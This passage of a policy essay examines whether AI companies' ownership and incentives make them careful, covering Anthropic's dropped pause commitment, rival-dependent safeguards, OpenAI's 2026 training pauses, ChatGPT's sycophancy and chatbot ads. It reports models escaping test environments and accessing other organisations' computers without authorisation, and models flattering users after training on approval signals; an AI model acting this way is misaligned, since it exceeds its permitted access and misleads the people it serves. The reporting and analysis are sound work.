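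In Australia, however, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) followed 205,079 people through their first year in a care home and found no difference in deaths between government and for-profit homes, while nonprofit homes did best. Compared with nonprofit homes, the risk of death was 13% higher in for-profit homes in cities, and in less remote regional areas it was 17% higher in for-profit homes and 20% higher in government ones. Residents of government homes had fewer unplanned hospital stays, though. An overview of nine systematic reviews, summarised in *Comparing public and private providers*, similarly found that for-profit providers did worse than nonprofits, but that neither differed clearly from public ones.

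The finding that applies best to AI is that owners cut things patients can't see, even in heavily regulated industries. An AI company's safety researchers are a little like a hospital's nurses, in that customers will seldom notice if there are too few of them. The studies also suggest that how hard owners push for profit matters along with legal form, so there is more reason to worry about a company that urgently needs money than about one that doesn't.

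But the patients in these studies are the people the hospital serves, while AI's worst harms may fall on people who aren't the developer's customers. Hospitals also aren't racing to build something that could put all the others out of business, so a nonprofit hospital can worry less about its rivals than a nonprofit developing leading AI models probably could. And nonprofit hospitals can cover their costs by treating patients, whereas nobody has shown that a nonprofit can fund leading AI models without taking investors.

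### Proposals for AI

Proposals to take AI away from companies have moved from academic papers into politics. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Techdirt, 2026) attacks Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) argues that every big change in technology brings calls for central control in the name of safety or jobs.

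A government can own part of an AI company without controlling it. If the Treasury owned a tenth of the company, it would gain from a profitable release but might still be unable to stop a dangerous one. The government would also have a new reason to regulate the company leniently.

The least drastic proposal is to pay for more nonprofit research. A nonprofit with no product to sell can publish what it finds and test other people's models without worrying about sales. But nonprofits struggle to raise enough money to do more than that, as OpenAI found when it was one.

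Universities have the same problem, so some governments buy computing power for them. The United States has planned a National AI Research Resource, and Britain and the European Union have similar schemes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost £585 million, but that if past trends continued, a data centre for the largest training run possible in 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars. Universities also publish their work and let many people come and go, which helps science but makes it harder to guard a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Public computing power would mainly help outsiders check what companies do.

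Only a national project, or several countries together, could realistically replace the companies at the front. Belfield ranks these two against private projects on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical to set up | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Well protected against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful to test AI before using it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
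| Widely accepted as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to set off a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for those in charge to abuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Private and national projects tie when their ranks are added up, at 16 each, though this is a crude way to compare them. A national project is better at preventing theft, because a state can vet staff and use its intelligence agencies. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 could reliably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee from stealing a model. But a national project also gives one government a tool it could use against its own citizens, and other countries may fear it enough to race or even attack.

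The race model gives a rough idea of that trade-off. Suppose five companies merge into two national projects. If the governments mind losing no more than the companies did, the world is safer because fewer teams are racing. But if they mind twice as much, enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, and the chance of disaster stays at 67% when all teams know each other's capabilities.

Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. The model is the F-35 fighter, which several countries paid for and the American company Lockheed Martin builds. Countries that contributed more got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. An AI partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if that worked, and eventually absorb the remaining Western projects. Allies could share the cost and would bring things America lacks, such as Taiwan's chip factories and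 the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Several governments would have to agree on important decisions, so it would be harder for any one of them to misuse the AI.

Belfield's case for the partnership has some weak points. The F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns. China would be outside the partnership, and its leaders might not see much difference between an American project and an American project with allies, so the partnership's top rank for avoiding war seems too high. Belfield also expects private investors to fund much of it because they see a clear return, which would bring in the pressure for profit. The whole argument assumes that the best AI will keep needing vastly more computing power, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken it.

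| Organisation | Money | Speed | Secrecy | Security | Accountability | Concentration of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For-profit company | Investors and customers | Fast | Hides its methods, but has to show customers a product | Better than a university, worse than a state | Stockholders, customers, regulators, courts and press | Limited while rivals are close behind |
| Nonprofit research body | Donations and grants, too little for the largest models | Slow | Low | Usually weak | Its own board and an attorney general | Low |
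| University with public computing power | Government grants, too little for the largest models | Slow | Very low | Weak | Funders and other researchers | Low |
| National project | Taxes and borrowing | Fast if politicians make it a priority | High | Strongest | Voters and legislators, who may see little of it | Highest |
| Allied partnership | Several governments, companies and investors | Slow to set up | High | Strong, but with more people to vet | Several governments that can object | High, but shared |

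### What a government can do to its own public

Supporters of a national project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The American government's later testing of nuclear weapons is a warning. Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. The agency was also in charge of protecting the public from the tests, and it assured people living downwind that they were in no danger.

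Fallout had been spoiling photographic film, so the commission told film manufacturers about the tests in advance. It did not warn families whose children drank milk from cows that grazed on contaminated grass. An analysis at the National Cancer Institute in the 1990s estimated that radioactive iodine from the tests would cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, though the true number could be anywhere from 11,000 to more than 200,000.

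Nearly 1,200 people sued, and in 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent. Three years later an appeals court threw out the judgment, because the law protects the government from lawsuits over its policy choices. Congress apologised and set up a compensation scheme in 1990, almost four decades after the tests began.

The commission did this without any pressure from stockholders. It hurried because of rivalry with the Soviet Union, and secrecy and legal immunity made it easy to ignore the people it hurt. A national AI project in a race with China could be just as hurried, secret and legally protected. But governments also ended this kind of testing when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. AI companies would find it much harder to make and enforce a deal like that on their own.

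### In defence of several companies

Defenders of the companies argue that the public is safer when the people who build AI don't also police it. The Atomic Energy Commission lacked that separation and had to judge its own work. When a company builds AI, a regulator can fine it, a court can order it to hand over documents, and a journalist can publish what an unhappy employee says without breaking secrecy laws that carry prison sentences. A company can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, while a government laboratory would have had little choice.

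Competition adds another check. Each company can test the others' products and advertise the flaws it finds. An engineer who objects to a decision can resign and find similar work elsewhere, and a user who thinks one chatbot is pushing a political line can switch to another. None of that is possible if a single project employs all the engineers and runs the only model.

Some of these benefits don't depend on private ownership. Hart and colleagues point out that a government can have several public organisations compete. In the United States, for example, the nuclear weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos have competed since 1952. But both answer to the same government, so they can correct each other's errors in physics more easily than they can resist a president.

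However, rivals can only criticise what they can see, and the most dangerous model may be one that a company uses internally and never sells. Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt. The rivalry that lets companies expose each other's mistakes also makes them hurry, and this check disappears if one company gets far ahead. That company would have as much power as a national project, but voters couldn't remove its leaders.

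## Do AI companies slow down or spend on safety when it costs them?

If self-interest makes AI companies careful, we would expect them to sometimes slow down or spend heavily on safety even when no law requires it, but if competition and investors drive their decisions, we would expect only precautions that cost them little. Executives' promises can't show which is true, because a careless company would make them too.

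A decision is good evidence of restraint if it lost the company money or weakened its position against rivals, if nobody outside the company forced it, and if it lasted. A decision that follows the company's own written rules still counts as voluntary, since the company can rewrite them. The record so far is mixed by this standard.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a company's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model became able to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. Williams and Freund describe the policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause development and release if Anthropic couldn't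 get the safeguards ready in time.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4, including filters that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons, even though it wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold. No regulator required this, and the safeguards are still in place. However, Anthropic says their cost was reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what it would do if safety were very expensive. In the same month, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic said that few employees could do so and that outsiders were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model.

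On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It had also promised, for a later stage, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but it now only recommends this for the industry.

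Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act.
- The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, for example, had found that the highest of its security levels wasn't yet possible.
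- If careful companies paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a costly pause.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by making the change, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. An Anthropic executive, quoted by Semafor, said it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." People who worry about competition had predicted something close to this.

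The timing also looks bad. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet fully do the work of a junior AI researcher, but that it was getting harder to be confident about this. Once a model could do that work, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy dropped this threshold and kept only a much higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done some of this explaining without being required to.

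Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to leave it in place and break it later. They also point out that the promise had always been conditional. Since October 2024, a footnote had let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But if sympathetic experts never expected a pause, the public had been relying on a promise worth much less than it seemed. Williams and Freund agree that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

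The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe or until it loses its lead. If every close competitor has shown that its safeguards are strong, Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good. Neither rule applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition puts the most pressure on Anthropic to hurry. An April 2026 update clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit.

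In place of the commitment it dropped, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it went ahead with them. These publications could make its decisions easier to criticise, but Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause.

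Anthropic lost only some trust by rewriting its policy, and the change removed a burden it might have faced later. This supports the view that competition gradually weakens good intentions. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it isn't clear that the old policy would have stopped any model it has released since. The change is therefore better evidence about the value of a company's promises than about how carefully it releases models.

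### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Other companies also make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their own models' risks with those of other companies' models.

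In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and still protect the public better than the other developer does. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that sentence in September but may still lower its security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta counts a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe couldn't happen without that model.

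A reasonable argument supports these provisions. If anyone can already download a model that gives good instructions for making a weapon, a second company's filters will stop few attackers. The filters still cost money and block some harmless questions from students and doctors. The company might do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose leaving out a safeguard seriously harms one in every million users. A rival with 20 million users that leaves it out will harm 20 people. If a company with 800 million users then does the same because its rival already has, it will harm another 800.

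A company also has to know that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always infer them from how a model behaves. If Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it would struggle to judge a rival's model. A company that wants to save money also has a reason to assume its rival's safeguards are weaker.

Williams and colleagues worry most about what happens when several companies have such provisions. One careless release could lead many of them to relax their safeguards at once, or each could accept a small increase in risk that the next company then treats as normal. OpenAI's promise to protect the public better than the other developer does would slow this decline, but standards could still fall almost to the level of the least careful company. Williams and colleagues point out that a regulator would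 be unlikely to let an aviation company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments or done things on other organisations' computers without being asked. OpenAI stopped some of its work in response, which is a better test of restraint than a promise.

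On 7 August OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. A model at this level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow its work on Astra until the safeguards were ready.

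Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model gets rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In a post about the same decision, the company also said that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

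OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. Outsiders can check only part of that claim. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the best-known incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than three hours of revenue at the rate OpenAI reached in November.

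The continuing costs may be much larger. OpenAI now uses AI systems to monitor its models during training and testing, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI will presumably pay for the extra computing for as long as it keeps the system, so the monitoring is better evidence of lasting restraint than a two-week pause.

Other research seems to have continued quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Many of these could have been small experiments run by AI agents, so the record doesn't mean that holding back the largest run had no downside for OpenAI. The delay to Astra was also short. By 10 September, 34 days after OpenAI's warning, a version of ChatGPT for banks was using the model.

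OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI decided to start a new training run instead of restarting the one in which the latest incident had occurred. That means losing at least some of the computing time already spent on the run. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers stayed online. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and OpenAI has since run its most advanced training without live internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

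No regulator ordered either pause, and President Trump said in September that America would not be "putting on brakes." But OpenAI was under considerable pressure. Lawmakers and experts were calling for a slowdown, and several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that more researchers would have left without the August pause. OpenAI also had practical reasons to pause, since a model that escapes a test environment could damage the company's systems or expose it to lawsuits.

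The pauses therefore support the view that self-interest can make a company careful, at least after an incident that people notice and can trace to it. They are weaker evidence that companies will be careful about dangers that haven't yet caused public embarrassment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that a delay's length matters less than whether it gives a company enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Even a short pause can be enough by that test, but outsiders have no good way to check whether OpenAI met the standard.

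Anthropic took a different position that August. Four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other computers during tests, after someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. According to the 北京商报 article, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training that wasn't essential. Those engineers would otherwise have been improving things the company sells, so this was a real cost, though it is unclear how long the arrangement lasted. (Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms for using its models is another case where it took a commercial risk, but it wasn't a decision to slow down.)

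OpenAI's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026 could have been more expensive than either pause, because it delayed access to a large new source of money. In June, OpenAI had confidentially filed papers for a sale, but on 11 September Sam Altman told Fortune that the industry's safety problems made this "an ill-advised moment to go public." *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 20% between June and July, so weak sales weren't an obvious reason to wait.

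Besides wanting to keep stock-market investors from interfering with safety work, Altman may have thought they would pay less for shares in a company whose models kept getting out of control. That would be ordinary financial caution. The public can't tell from the decision alone which reason mattered more.

| Step | Cost to the company | Trigger | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic adds stricter safeguards (May 2025) | Moderate, by its own account | Its own policy, after uncertain test results | Still in place |
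| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause (February 2026) | Some lost trust | Rivals, ambiguous tests and little government action | Still in effect |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra (August 2026) | A later release | Its own framework | At most about five weeks before the model was in a product |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (announced August 2026) | Delayed research | An incident and fears about Astra's abilities | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
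| OpenAI adds monitoring (August 2026) | About 20% more computing power for the models it monitors | The same | Open-ended |
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers to safety and reliability (2026) | Less work on products | Incidents during tests | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training (September 2026) | Delay and an abandoned training run | A further incident | 11 days |
| OpenAI puts off selling shares (September 2026) | Later access to investors' money | Safety, according to Altman | At least until 2027 |

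### Calls to slow down together

The companies' leaders say they would slow down more if their rivals did too. If so, they should be willing to help create rules that bind all of them, even if the rules are expensive. Their statements on this became much more specific during 2026.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included people with power over AI research, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like the companies to start designing ways to slow down together before the government got involved.

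The companies' leaders jointly called for a slower pace on 12 September, a few days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Berkowitz described the leaders' new position as putting safety before growth, even at a cost. Martin was more sceptical in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, and thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Eight days after the call, OpenAI was still training its latest models, which is compatible with a slower pace. An incident that day led to its second pause.

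OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that companies should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning before continuing it. In a policy statement, OpenAI has also promised to work with other leading companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support." A voluntary standard could be a useful test of the companies' sincerity, because they wouldn't need to wait for Congress. But competition law might limit how far they could go, and a company that ignored the standard would gain an advantage.

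The requests became stronger on 1 and 2 December. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. According to a summary of that article, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said companies should prove that their safety measures work before building more capable systems.

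A pause of that length would be about four to eight times as long as either of OpenAI's, and it would apply before anything had gone wrong. If Anthropic paused alone, that would be strong evidence that the company puts safety above its competitive position. Proposing the pause as a rule for everyone risks much less of that position, since rivals would have to wait too.

David Sacks had already dared the companies to slow down without the government. He called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Audits do tend to favour large companies, because they take up a larger share of a small company's income. But the pause would mostly affect companies that already have very capable models, including Anthropic, so it is a less obvious way to keep out competitors. Asking for such a rule is at least weak evidence of sincerity, because the government might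 agree.

After the February rewrite, Williams and Freund argued that if the main problem was that no company could slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. By December, Anthropic was asking for rules much stricter than anything it had promised to do by itself, which partly answers their criticism.

### Scores for the companies' promises

Outsiders have also tried to compare the companies more systematically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions.

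Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks | 17% | 39% |
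| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying promises that its competitors have already made. This weakens the excuse that better promises are impractical, although making all of them could be a greater burden than any company has yet accepted. The gap is largest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from older industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audits, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior official responsible for risk.

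Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. In many frameworks, companies use words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity, or write that they "may consider" a pause. A company can keep promises this vague whatever it does, so outsiders can't use them to predict whether it will slow down when slowing down is expensive.

The scores have serious limits as evidence of restraint. They measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company follows it. Two careful graders could disagree about a score, and the criteria are based on a risk management framework that one of the study's authors helped write. Anthropic rewrote its policy about two months after the study came out, so its 34% applies to a version no longer in force. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can take a costly step soon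 after graders have found its written promises vague.

The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, covers companies' other safety practices as well as their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six areas. Its wider scope makes it more likely to reveal when a company's conduct doesn't match its documents. But it has about half as many indicators, spread over more subjects, so it examines the frameworks in less detail.

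Anthropic's first place may not be due to its being a public benefit corporation, because it differs from the other companies in several other ways. Its founders cared about safety before they chose its legal form, so their beliefs could explain both the form and the score. It sells mainly to businesses, which may want written assurances about safety. It can also afford to employ people to write and carry out a detailed policy, which a smaller company may not be able to do.

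The other companies' scores help a little to separate these explanations. Google and Microsoft are much richer than Anthropic but scored lower, so money alone doesn't produce a good framework. Cohere also sells mainly to businesses and came last, so having business customers isn't enough either. Separating the founders' influence from that of the legal form is much harder, because it would require a public benefit corporation whose founders cared little about safety, or an ordinary company whose founders cared a great deal. With only 12 companies, one or two of them public benefit corporations, a single unusual company can decide the result. Even if legal form made no difference, any given company would have a 1 in 12 chance of coming first.

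OpenAI adds little to the comparison. In April 2025, it wrote the framework that was current at the time of the study. Its business became a public benefit corporation months later, so the new form can't explain the score. xAI published its framework after giving up its public benefit status.

Both public benefit corporations and conventional for-profit companies have made their safeguards depend on their rivals'. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, broadened its provision for this in October 2024, four months before Google DeepMind introduced one. Anthropic was also a public benefit corporation when it made, and later withdrew, its promise to pause.

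## Do sales reward products that are good for users?

AI companies adjust their products far more often than they have to decide whether to pause training. If people buy what is good for them, a company that tries to increase sales will make these product decisions well. Whether it makes them well depends a good deal on how it charges, because each way of charging rewards a different kind of use.

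### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising

If a subscriber paid $20 a month and each message cost the company one cent to answer, the company would make $15 a month from someone who sent 500 messages and lose $10 on someone who sent 3,000. Such a company has little reason to keep subscribers chatting, but it needs them to feel every month that the product is worth renewing. That usually rewards a useful product. But people can be grateful for bad advice, and a lonely person who relies on a chatbot for companionship is unlikely to cancel.

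Businesses often pay for the amount of text a model reads and writes. If a coding agent takes 20 steps to do a job that needed 10, the AI company may earn twice as much. But the customer sees the bill and can try the same job on a rival's model. A more serious problem is that businesses often pay for models that other people talk to. A travel agency that builds a booking assistant may want it to sell expensive flights.

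Every message from a free user costs an AI company money. If the company shows ads, it gains from longer conversations once the ads earn more than the computing costs. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer calls the advertiser a second customer, with more money than the first, and expects developers to start putting the advertiser's needs ahead of the user's. Ads can also help users by funding access for people who can't afford a subscription. In Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson described wider access as the company's goal.

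| Source of revenue | The company earns more when | How this can hurt users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriptions | More people sign up and renew | Flattery and dependence can keep people paying |
| Usage fees from businesses | Customers give the model more work, or it uses more text for each task | Businesses may use the model against the interests of their own customers |
| Advertising | People spend longer with the product and buy what advertisers sell | Conversations may run longer than users need, and advice may come to favour advertisers |

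### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began agreeing with people far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version fed users' anger and doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

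During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong with an answer. But users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

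A small change in how training signals are weighted can be enough to push a model towards flattery. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training then favours flattery even though nobody at the company asked for it.

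Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked expert staff to try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated test results were mostly good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The users liked the new version. Some of the experts said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though none of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the experts' unease and released the model, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

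The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT follows in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block a release over problems with a model's personality or honesty even when user trials looked good, to give its testers' impressions more weight, and to announce even small updates. It also said it would pay more attention to users' long-term satisfaction.

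Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account, but it is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company. OpenAI doesn't mention revenue, and a nonprofit that judged its chatbot by users' approval could have made the same mistake. Still, OpenAI gave more weight to data on what users liked and how they used the product than to its testers' doubts, and a company would use much the same data to predict sales.

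The quick reversal supports the view that bad products get punished. But users in the trial had liked the flattering version, and OpenAI withdrew it only after a full release, when people had begun to complain. Milder flattery might never have caused an outcry.

### What flattery does to people

Milder flattery seems to be normal. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

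In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The flattering AI approved about as often as leading commercial systems do. People who talked to it felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In a related experiment, telling people that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

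The experiment compared an approving AI with a critical one, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI making people sorrier. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with a neutral AI. In a single conversation about a conflict, flattery didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. This weakens the more alarming reading of the earlier result, though Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral answer as quiet approval.

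Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those with an AI talked to it every other day about personal matters such as relationships and careers. By the end, people with the flattering AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for those with a neutral AI. People with the flattering AI were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. These effects are small, but three weeks is a short time and many people use chatbots.

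Instead of tiring of flattery, people in this trial felt better understood by the flattering AI as the weeks went on, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Most of them chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, while those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice. The other 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging AI, so there is a market for candour. But if two chatbots were otherwise identical, the one that flattered more would probably attract more users, and competition would then push companies to make their chatbots more flattering.

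### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI (2026) said the ads wouldn't influence answers and conversations would stay private. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI doesn't show ads to people under 18 or around sensitive topics such as health and politics. Within six weeks the ads were reportedly earning about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the $50 billion a year OpenAI was earning in November, although its advertising has grown since.

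Outsiders can't easily tell which personal data OpenAI uses to choose ads. In February, The Decoder reported that a user's previous chats helped determine which ad appeared. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI used only the current topic. The company may have narrowed its targeting, or the two reports may describe different settings.

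By October, OpenAI was testing ads that appear while a user waits for an answer (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). It has also built a system that infers what a person wants from several messages and then runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

The best outside evidence on ChatGPT's ads is an audit by Emma Lurie and three colleagues, summarised in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly distinct from ChatGPT's answers, so users could recognise them, though this doesn't prove that the answers were unbiased.

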